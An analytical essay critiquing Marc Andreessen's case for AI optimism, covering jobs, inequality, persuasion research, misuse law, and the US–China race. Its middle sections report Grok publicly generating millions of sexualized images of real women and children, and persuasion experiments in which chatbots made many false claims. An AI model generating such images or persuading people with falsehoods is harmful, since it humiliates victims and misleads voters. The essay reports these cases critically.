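This argument doesn't work. If AI can do each new job as well as a person and for less money, entrepreneurs have no reason to hire people in any round of the cycle, so repeating it adds output but no jobs. Lower prices raise people's spending power only if they still have an income.

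Suppose a worker writes ten reports a day, and an AI writes equally good ones for $2 each. No employer will pay the worker more than $20 a day, because $20 buys ten reports from the AI. If the AI's price falls to $0.20, the ceiling on the worker's pay falls to $2, even though he works as fast as before. He can still buy as much as he used to if everything he buys also gets 90% cheaper. If other prices only halve, his $2 buys what $4 used to buy, and he is 80% poorer. Rent is a particular worry, since AI can't make more land in the middle of a city.

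The essay's wage argument fits a different kind of worker, one who uses AI but can't be replaced by it. If clients insist that a person check every report, and AI lets her finish fifty a day instead of ten, she can earn more even if the price of a report halves. The theory of marginal productivity holds in both cases, since it predicts higher wages when AI complements a worker and lower wages when AI replaces one.

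Andreessen once described the hard case differently. Mother Jones' *What Marc Andreessen Gets Wrong About Our Future Robot Overlords* (2014) quotes him predicting that machines would provide everyone with free housing, energy, health care, food and transport, and that "Zero jobs in those fields remain". He expected people to spend their time on arts, sciences and exploration. That would solve the report writer's problem, but somebody will own those machines, and falling prices would not make the owners give their output away.

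Andreessen was still optimistic about jobs in 2026. Fortune (2026) called his firm a16z's case "powerful" and placed both him and the firm in the "excited" camp, a label from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. It also quoted the economist Anton Korinek, who thinks that if developers achieve artificial general intelligence, "labor itself becomes optional for the economy". Andreessen told Joe Rogan that spring that AI had already reached that level, so he can't easily treat Korinek's scenario as remote.

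### The reply from comparative advantage

Andreessen's optimism has a better defence than the one he gives. In 1817 the economist David Ricardo explained why a country that is better than others at making everything still gains by importing some goods. It does best to focus on the goods where its advantage is greatest and buy the rest. In 2024 the economics writer Noah Smith applied this principle, comparative advantage, to AI.

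Suppose an hour on a powerful computer can produce either 100 reports or medical research worth $1,000. Using the hour for reports means giving up the research, so each report costs $10. While computing power is that scarce, nobody will sell AI reports for less than $10, and a person who writes ten reports a day can earn up to $100 a day, even though the machine is far faster.

The reply fails when computing power stops being scarce. Companies will keep building computers as long as an hour of computing earns more than it costs to supply. Once they have enough machines for all the best research, the most valuable remaining use of an hour might be worth only $20. A report then costs $0.20, and the writer's pay falls back to $2 a day. Economist Pascual Restrepo's *We Won't Be Missed* (2025) reaches a similar result by modelling an economy in which computers can do all valuable work. In the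 model, wages settle at the cost of the computing power needed to reproduce a person's work, and labour's share of total income shrinks towards zero.

Comparative advantage also guarantees only that people will have something to sell, not that they can live on what they earn. Data centres need land and electricity too, and could raise the price of both for people whose pay is falling. Some jobs, such as priest and footballer, would survive because customers want a human to do them. It is hard to say whether there would be enough of these jobs for everyone.

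### Self-checkout and slow transitions

AI could also hurt workers long before it matches them at everything. In *Power and Progress* (2023), the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson warn of "so-so automation", which replaces workers without raising productivity much. Gideon Lichfield used the idea against Andreessen in *WIRED*, citing supermarket self-checkout.

If a cashier costs a shop $1.00 per customer and a self-checkout machine costs $0.95, the shop has a reason to install the machine. But even if it passes on the whole saving, each customer has only five cents more to spend elsewhere, and now has to scan the groceries. The cashier has lost a job, and five cents a customer won't create many new ones. If the machine cost $0.10, the saving would be eighteen times larger, and the extra spending might create new jobs as Andreessen argues. So a mediocre machine can be worse for workers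 than an excellent one. Andreessen could fairly reply that mediocre machines usually improve.

Andreessen also gives no timescale for this chain of events. The economic historian Robert Allen calculated in 2009 that output per worker in Britain rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by only 12%. Wages grew much faster after 1840, so the Industrial Revolution supports Andreessen over two centuries, but a weaver who was 30 in 1800 would have been 70 by then.

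### Young workers in exposed jobs

The clearest sign of trouble so far is in American payroll records. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses data from the payroll company ADP, covering January 2021 to June 2026, on a fixed set of firms that together employ 3.5 to 5 million people. It sorts occupations into five groups by how far large language models could take over or speed up their tasks. From November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, to June 2026, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed jobs was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with their employment in the other jobs, up from a 15% shortfall in July 2025. Experienced workers had no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample grew by about 6%.

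Several details point to AI as a cause. Firms hired fewer young people but didn't lay off more of them. The losses were concentrated where people mostly use AI to automate tasks, while employment was flat or rising where they mostly use it to assist them. Interest rates, which rose steeply in 2022, could also explain the losses, but the gap between the most and least exposed groups is still about 18 percentage points after adjusting for them. *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026), by the same three economists, argues that interest rates affect employment overall but don't explain why entry-level hiring fell so much more than other hiring.

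Education is harder to rule out as an explanation. Allowing for the share of graduates in each occupation halves the gap to about 9 points. Allowing for interest rates and remote work too leaves 8 points, which could be due to chance. Graduates may have faced a bad job market for other reasons, or AI may have caused it. The exposed and less exposed occupations also diverged before ChatGPT, particularly during the pandemic, and the recent gap is smaller in national surveys. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their results descriptive and don't claim to have shown that AI caused them.

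A Danish study, *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard 2026), gives a reason to doubt that it did. In late 2024, Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces, in eleven occupations that AI chatbots seemed likely to affect, including software developers, accountants and teachers. They linked the answers to official records of pay and hours, and compared people who had adopted chatbots with similar people who hadn't, before and after the tools arrived. Average effects on pay and hours were close to zero, and the data ruled out average effects larger than 2%.

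Like the American economists, Humlum and Vestergaard found that employment of early-career workers in exposed occupations had declined, but no more at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use than at those that didn't. If AI were replacing young workers, one would expect the firms using it most to cut back most. Both studies could be right, because firms without chatbots may also have held back on hiring, either because they expected to adopt AI soon or because their competitors had it. The Danish records also stop in December 2024, and the American gap kept widening for another eighteen months as models improved.

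The Danish results partly support Andreessen. Some workers took on new tasks such as checking AI output, and those who changed occupation after adopting chatbots saw their earnings grow 12 percentage points faster than other employed workers. This is the sort of adjustment he predicts. But he also says that when technology makes a worker more productive, either the employer or a rival will pay that worker more. Two years after ChatGPT's launch, even workers who reported large productivity gains weren't earning measurably more as a result.

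### The economy as a whole

Nobody has found mass unemployment. Researchers at Yale's Budget Lab, writing for Brookings, found that the mix of occupations in the American labour market was broadly stable in the 33 months after ChatGPT's launch, to about August 2025. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026) put unemployment at 4.0% in November 2026, down from 4.5% a year earlier. The rate fell because the labour force shrank by about a million, while the number of people with jobs hardly changed. Hourly pay rose by 3.0% over the year. Rainey's *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (2026) put inflation at 3.7%, so an hour's pay bought slightly less than before.

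There is also little sign of the productivity boom that Andreessen promised. Output per hour grew by 2.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*), about the average since the Second World War. Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) gives an annualized rate of 3.6% for that quarter alone, but quarterly figures are volatile. Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, thinks the productivity gains so far predate AI (Roytburg, 2026, *Workers’ share of America’s income is at a record low*).

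Andreessen has been right about unemployment so far. But he predicted stable employment because he expected AI to raise productivity and create new work, and the national figures are just as consistent with AI having changed little yet.

### Who gets the gains

Andreessen then argues that even if AI does take the jobs, its owners' greed will keep them from ending up with everything. The owner of a technology makes the most money by selling it to as many people as possible, and competitors force the price down until nearly everyone can afford it. He concludes that customers "capture most of the generated value", and that Marx was wrong to expect the owners of capital to take all the wealth.

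Andreessen supports the point about customers with a link to NBER's *Who Gains from Innovation?* (2004), which summarizes research by the economist William Nordhaus. Nordhaus estimated that between 1948 and 2001, innovators in American business outside farming kept about 2.2% of the benefit of new technology as profit above the normal return on their investment. He based this on estimates that innovators capture 7% of the benefit in the first year and that their share then shrinks by 20% a year as patents expire and rivals copy them. If an invention is worth $100 a year to society, the inventor gets $7 in the first year, $5.60 in the second and $4.48 in the third. The inventor's total never exceeds $35, while society keeps gaining $100 a year. In his paper, *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004), Nordhaus calls the producers' share "minuscule".

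This is good evidence for Andreessen's claim about customers, though AI may not be an average technology. According to NBER, drug companies with strong patents may keep a large part of the benefit, while better weather forecasts, which rest on public knowledge, benefit almost everyone else. AI has features of both. Few companies can afford to train a leading model, but those that can face price competition from open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run.

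The estimate is much less informative about inequality. It leaves out the normal return on investment, which also goes to people who own capital, and it doesn't measure how the benefits are divided among customers. Even a tiny share can make a few people extremely rich, which can greatly widen the gap between rich and poor even when everyone is better off. Suppose AI creates $10 trillion of value and innovators keep 2.2% of it. The other $9.78 trillion, divided equally, gives each of the world's 8 billion people about $1,200. The innovators get $220 billion, or $220 million each if there are a thousand of them.

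### Buying a Tesla and owning Tesla

In Andreessen's own example, the technology's owner also becomes very rich. In 2006 Elon Musk published a plan for Tesla: build an expensive sports car, use the money to build an affordable car, and use that money to build an even more affordable one. Andreessen says Musk did exactly this, "becoming the richest man in the world as a result".

Tesla is only a fairly good example of wide access. Many more people can buy one than could afford the first sports car, but even the cheapest model costs more than most people in the world earn in a year. A driver who would have paid $45,000 for a car and gets it for $40,000 gains $5,000 in consumer surplus, the difference between what buyers would have paid and what they do pay. Millions of drivers may have gained a similar amount, but buying a car didn't give them a stake in the company. Musk owns a large part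 of it, and selling to more people made him richer, as Andreessen says, so the example can't show that wide access prevents wealth from concentrating.

Most car buyers don't lose their jobs when Tesla gets better at making cars. With AI, however, the customer who gains most from cheap reports may be the report writer's employer. The writer can use the same chatbot at home for free, but that won't replace his wages if he loses his job.

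Workers' share of income was already falling. *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (Phillips, 2026) reports that labour received 66.2% of American nonfarm business income at the end of 1960 and 53.7% at the start of 2026. *A new low for American workers* (Crosby, 2026) puts the share at 52.8% in the second quarter, the lowest since records began in 1947, and reports that corporate profits rose 9% from the previous quarter. The share was 63.9% in early 2000, and its fall to 52.8% means that hourly compensation, measured in the prices of what businesses produce, has fallen by about a sixth relative to output per hour since then.

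Generative AI can't have caused most of this, since the share has mostly been between 54% and 57% since 2010. But the record weakens Andreessen's assumption that workers' pay keeps up with their productivity. Philip Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel argue in *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025) that AI could make the problem much worse. In the past, they say, machines needed people to run them, so investing in more machines also made workers more valuable. If machines can run themselves, owners can keep reinvesting without hiring anyone, and income goes increasingly to whoever owned the most at the start. Their argument depends on nearly complete automation, which has not happened.

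### Housing, education and health care

Andreessen agrees that inequality is a problem, but says technology isn't driving it. He blames housing, education and health care, which he says resist technology and are where government most often blocks it. His argument has some merit. Poorer households spend a larger share of their income on rent, so expensive housing hurts them most. The economist Matthew Rognlie found in 2015 that housing accounted for nearly all the long-run rise in capital's share of income, after depreciation, in the large rich economies he studied. Strict limits on building are one reason homes are scarce.

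Government is only one reason that schools and hospitals have become expensive. In the 1960s the economist William Baumol pointed out that when factories become more productive and pay more, hospitals have to raise pay to keep their nurses, even though a nurse can't bathe patients any faster than before, so costs would rise even without regulation. AI that saved nurses' time would help under either explanation, so Andreessen is right that keeping it out of hospitals could be costly.

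Andreessen's claim that technology isn't driving inequality is much harder to defend. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated in 2022 that 50% to 70% of the change in the American wage structure from 1980 to 2016 came from falling relative wages among workers who did routine tasks in rapidly automating industries. Housing can't explain the fall in labour's share of business income either, because the official measure excludes the rental value of owner-occupied homes. Cheaper rent and medicine would make low-paid workers better off, but the profits from AI would still go to its owners.

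## Harmful output, misuse and the race with China

On jobs and inequality, Andreessen at least argues that the harm people fear won't happen. He takes a different approach to the second of his five risks, that AI will ruin society with hate speech, misinformation and other harmful output. Here he argues about who would get to decide what counts as harmful. He draws on the fights over social media moderation, which he watched from a "front row seat" (he joined Facebook's board in 2008), and reasons from them to AI in five steps:

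1. Any service that carries or generates speech will restrict some of it, such as child pornography and incitement to violence.
2. Once a system for restricting speech exists, officials and activists demand that it cover more and more.
3. This has been happening on social media for a decade.
4. The same people now want the same controls on AI, under the name of "alignment".
5. AI will probably become "the control layer for everything", so whoever controls its output will have far more power than any social media censor.

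He concludes that readers should not let "the thought police" suppress AI.

If the first two steps are both true, every service has to restrict something and any restriction leads to ever more. Nobody could then avoid the slope, and there would be little point in telling people to resist it. Jacobs makes a similar objection, that if the danger of abuse ruled out a rule, we could have no laws at all. Andreessen is also wrong to call the slope "an inevitability", since Twitter loosened its rules after Elon Musk bought it in 2022 and Meta ended its American fact-checking programme in 2025. The weaker claim that people often stretch rules written for extreme cases is fair.

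But even a sound argument about censors doesn't settle whether AI's output does harm. If a chatbot gives someone the wrong dose of a medicine, the mistake is just as harmful whatever the motives of the people who want to correct it. Andreessen doesn't address that question, and tells readers who favour restrictions that he "will not attempt to talk you out of this now".

### The word "alignment"

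Andreessen says that people worried about AI killing everyone used the term "AI safety", and that people worried about social harms use the newer term "AI alignment". This history is wrong, because the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long worried about extinction, was using "aligned" nine years before his essay. MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014) calls a smarter-than-human system "aligned" if it reliably pursues beneficial goals. It lists several challenges, including making such a system cooperate while its programmers correct their mistakes.

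The computer scientist Stuart Russell used the word in the same way, and his argument is not about hate speech. AI Impacts' *Stuart Russell’s description of AI risk* quotes his warning that a capable machine's objective may not be "perfectly aligned with the values of the human race", followed by the argument from instrumental convergence. He compares the problem to that of King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for.

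By 2023 companies were also using "alignment" to mean training chatbots not to give offensive answers, so the confusion Andreessen described was real. His question, "Whose human values?", is a good one for a chatbot that discusses abortion, but it matters much less for a machine that escapes its owners' control, because hardly anyone would approve of that.

### Chatbots that change minds

There is now good evidence that AI can change political opinions. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), later published in *Science*, reports experiments in which 76,977 British adults rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100. Most then talked to one of 19 language models instructed to persuade them, typically for about nine minutes, and rated the statement again. The average version of the chatbot moved opinions by 9.4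 points compared with a control group. The researchers estimate that a chatbot designed for maximum persuasion would move them by 15.9 points. In one experiment, 36% to 42% of the effect remained a month later.

Using voters' personal data to tailor a chatbot's arguments made it less than one point more persuasive, although many people had feared this kind of manipulation. Making a large number of factual claims worked much better, but many of the claims were false. When one version of GPT-4o was told to rely on facts and evidence, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The falsehoods look like a by-product of making so many claims, since telling a model to invent facts did not make it more persuasive.

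A follow-up study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026), compared AI with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the topics, prepared in advance and competed for cash, but AI was still 4.6 points more persuasive. When AI had to write at human speed and length, its advantage over debaters who had also been coached disappeared.

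The participants were paid volunteers who had agreed to a conversation, and outside a study many people would close the window. Changing someone's mind also isn't harmful in itself, since canvassers do it honestly every day. But it is reasonable to worry about a persuasive chatbot that gets a third of its facts wrong and can talk to millions of people at once. The results also give some support to Andreessen's fifth step, because if chatbots can move opinions this far, whoever trains the popular ones has real power. But if he finds that power frightening, he can't also treat the chatbots' output as harmless.

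### The Grok images

The clearest case of harmful output so far could be recognized as harmful without settling whose values were right. In late December 2025, users of Musk's social network X began asking its chatbot, Grok, to undress women and children in real photographs, and Grok posted the results publicly. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) reported in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in nine days, up from 311,762 in the previous nine. *The New York Times* conservatively estimated that 1.8 million of them were sexualized images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, using a broader definition and a sample of 20,000 images, estimated that Grok had posted about three million sexualized images, including more than 23,000 of children.

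On 8 January X limited image generation to some paying users, and the number of images fell significantly. The following week it stopped Grok's public account from producing pictures of real people in revealing clothing, though the separate app and website still generated sexual content in private. By then the British regulator Ofcom had opened a formal investigation, according to Bloomberg's *Musk’s X Probed by UK Over Grok’s Thousands of Sexualized Images* (2026).

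Too few restrictions caused the harm here, and adding a fairly simple one reduced it within days. Andreessen himself lists child pornography among the things nearly every society forbids. But the aftermath also gives him a point, because it shows that legislators can respond to a real harm with a bad rule. Minnesota passed a law against "nudification" tools, and Musk's AI company, xAI, sued to block it. Masnick (2026), in *The Worst Person You Know Just Filed A Good First Amendment Lawsuit*, has no sympathy for the tools or for Musk, yet calls the law "ridiculously overbroad" and pretty clearly unconstitutional.

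### Pressure from the other side

Andreessen also feared that the government would pressure AI companies to promote the morality of "coastal elites". The pressure came from the right instead. On 23 July 2025 Donald Trump, whom Andreessen had backed for president the year before, signed an order requiring federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. The order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), names diversity, equity and inclusion as a dogma that models must not favour, but does not name any right-wing dogma.

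The order is milder than the essay's "speech dictatorship". It covers only what the government buys, and a company can largely meet the neutrality rule by disclosing its model's instructions and specifications. But a company that loses a contract for breaking the rules must pay for removing its model, and a developer that sells the same model to everyone may change it for everyone. The order also cites a real failure, an image generator that changed the race or sex of historical figures such as the Founding Fathers. Andreessen was right to fear state pressure and to say that developers sometimes let their values distort the output. But he was wrong to treat that pressure as the project of one small group, because any government can apply it.

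### Are existing laws enough?

Andreessen agrees that the fifth risk he discusses, that AI will help bad people do bad things, is real. He still opposes restricting AI, first because he knows of no proposed bad use "that's not already illegal".

Sexual deepfakes were a counterexample when he wrote this. Some states had banned them, but publishing a fake nude of an adult became a federal crime only with the Take It Down Act, signed on 19 May 2025. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, describes the act as adding to a patchwork of state laws. Since 19 May 2026, platforms have also had to remove such images, and known identical copies, within 48 hours of a valid request. The Federal Trade Commission enforces this duty, which covers fake images as well as real ones (FTC, 2026).

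Andreessen's fallback is that if someone finds a new bad use, "we ban that use". Congress's criminal ban on nonconsensual intimate images was already in force when the Grok images appeared, but it didn't prevent them. Many showed people in bikinis, which the ban probably doesn't cover, and prosecutors can't easily charge so many people.

Existing laws did help with the worst cases. Police arrested several people for making child abuse images with Grok (Masnick, 2026, *xAI, Which Is Being Sued Over Grok’s CSAM Problem, Sues a User*). In November, Oregon and Virginia sued SpaceX, which now owns xAI. The states allege that it misled consumers about safety and deliberately gave Grok weaker safeguards to attract users (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations*). If the states are right, punishing only the users would leave out a company that made the abuse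 easy.

Gideon Lichfield objected in *WIRED* that some means of doing harm need rules of their own. Murder is illegal everywhere, but governments also control explosives, because arresting a bomber afterwards doesn't undo the deaths. The same goes for Andreessen's own example of a bioweapon, because an epidemic, unlike a theft from a bank, can't be reversed.

### Can anyone contain AI?

Andreessen's next reason is that AI is "the easiest material in the world to come by", and that stopping its spread would take a world government watching every computer. He is right about models that are already free to download. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, thousands of people have copies, and no law will get them all back. People can also improve the copies. In 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues had a second model pick the most persuasive of at least 12 possible replies from a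 small open-weight model. The small model's persuasive effect rose from about 6 points to 9, enough to match a much larger commercial model. However, the model that picked the replies was a version of GPT-4o, which is also a commercial model.

Training a new leading model, by contrast, takes enormous numbers of specialized chips, which only a few companies can make, and data centres that are hard to hide. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta plan combined capital spending of up to about $740 billion in 2026, according to figures in Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026). A government could regulate this kind of training by inspecting a small number of sites, without seizing anyone's laptop. Regulation would only delay the spread of new capabilities, since open-weight models have tended to catch up with the leaders within months or about a year, but the delay would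 be useful if people used it to prepare.

### Can AI defend as well as it attacks?

Andreessen's last reason is that the capabilities that make AI dangerous also make it a good defence. Software security tested this on a large scale in 2026. By mid-November, researchers had recorded more than 100,000 software vulnerabilities, over twice the total for 2025, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025*. The security firm VulnCheck credits AI with most of the increase. The share that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%, so they have roughly twice as many flaws to use (about 1,400 of 100,000, compared with 700 of 50,000).

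Finding a flaw protects people only once someone fixes it. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026), VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger of AI-found flaws and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers, so about 4% were fixed. Large companies can move faster. Krebs on Security reported that Microsoft fixed over 1,400 flaws in October alone. Defenders may still win in the long run, because a flaw usually stays fixed and AI can write patches too, but until then an attacker with similar tools needs only one unfixed flaw.

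Software is also a favourable case for defence, since a patch can reach millions of computers overnight, while a new vaccine takes months. Andreessen proposes countering fake videos with cryptographic signatures that authenticate real ones. These would help a voter who wonders whether a politician said something, but not the women in the Grok pictures. Grok posted those pictures under its own name, and they humiliated the women even when viewers knew they were fake.

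### The race with China

Andreessen's final argument is that going slowly is the real danger, because China might win "global AI dominance". It needs four premises, though he argues only for the first:

1. China's government wants AI as a tool of authoritarian control and intends to spread it abroad.
2. The winner will dominate AI worldwide, and the loser will get little.
3. Speed decides who wins.
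4. Going faster does not make a catastrophe more likely.

China does use AI for surveillance, but Andreessen goes too far in saying that it sees AI as a means of control, "full stop". The Chinese government's 2017 AI plan, which he links to, also covers factories, farms and hospitals. The second premise is shakier. In late 2026 American companies had the strongest models and Chinese companies were some months behind, so neither country had shut the other out. And if AI is as hard to contain as air, as Andreessen says when he discusses misuse, the West can't expect to keep it from China. A small lead might become permanent if AI greatly sped up AI research, but faster research would also leave less time to catch problems.

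From these premises he draws a five-point plan:

1. Big AI companies should build as fast as they can, without government protection from competitors.
2. Startups should be free to do the same, with no government help for them or their larger rivals.
3. Open-source AI should spread freely, with no regulatory barriers at all.
4. Governments and companies should use AI to defend society against misuse, and against disease, malnutrition and climate change.
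5. Governments, companies and scientists should together drive Western AI to global dominance, "including ultimately inside China itself".

A small example shows how much depends on the fourth premise. Suppose that winning the race is worth 10 to a country, a tie 5, losing 0, and a catastrophe −100 to both countries. If neither races, they tie. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 10% if both countries race, 5% if only one does, and zero if both are careful. When both race, each has a 90% chance of a tie and a 10% chance of catastrophe, so the expected result is 4.5 − 10 = −5.5. The table gives one country's expected result in each case.

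| | Rival races | Rival is careful |
|---|---|---|
| Race, no risk of catastrophe | 5 | 10 |
| Be careful, no risk of catastrophe | 0 | 5 |
| Race, with the risk | −5.5 | 4.5 |
| Be careful, with the risk | −5 | 5 |

Andreessen's case for maximum speed depends on his dismissal of the risk of killer AI. If there is no such risk, racing is better whatever the rival does, but if there is, caution is always better. Someone who disagrees with him about that risk can therefore share his whole view of China and still want to slow down.

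The numbers are invented, and the result is sensitive to them. If the risks are 4% and 2% instead, each country again does better by racing, but they get 0.8 each if both race and 5 each if both are careful. With the original risks but a slightly worse payoff for losing, −1, a country does better by being careful if its rival is careful, and by racing if its rival races. In both versions, the countries would gain from an agreement if each could trust the other to keep it.

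The best reply from Andreessen's side is that caution is hard to verify. Inspectors can count the chips in a data centre much more easily than they can tell what the chips are computing, and a government that slowed down while its rival cheated could lose its lead for nothing. That is a serious problem, but it is a reason to work on verification as well as to race. Andreessen takes his slogan, "We win, they lose", from Ronald Reagan's Cold War strategy. Reagan also signed a treaty with the Soviet Union in 1987 that eliminated a whole class of missiles and let each side inspect the other's bases.

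### Open source against dominance

The third point of Andreessen's plan, that open source should face no regulatory barriers "whatsoever", has turned out to conflict with the fifth, on China. In November 2026 the Republican chairs of two House committees reported that American companies, including Airbnb and DoorDash, were adopting Chinese open-weight models because they are cheap, work well and are easy to customize. The chairs called this a security risk and recommended barring the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure (The Record, *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*, 2026).

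The chairs also want America to build up its own open models, which fits both points better. But Chinese companies can download American models too, so each release gives away part of America's lead. Andreessen's worry about Chinese apps that serve as "front ends" for central control applies less to a model that an American firm runs on its own computers. The model's training may still have slanted it toward Beijing's views, though.

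### What Washington did

The US government has followed much of Andreessen's plan. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025, titled *Winning the Race*, favoured less regulation and encouraged open models. TechRepublic's *Trump Exec Order Mandates No 'Woke' AI in Government* describes three orders that Trump signed alongside it. One dealt with "woke" models, and the other two set up a programme to export American AI and opened federal land to data centres. Those two orders gave companies more active government help than Andreessen's call to simply let them compete would suggest.

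In September 2026 the administration moved somewhat closer to the people Andreessen had criticized, with voluntary commitments called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had since agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Trump still told foreign leaders in November that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg. Members of Congress have made three major proposals to regulate the most advanced models, one of which would require government approval before release. None had become law by early December.
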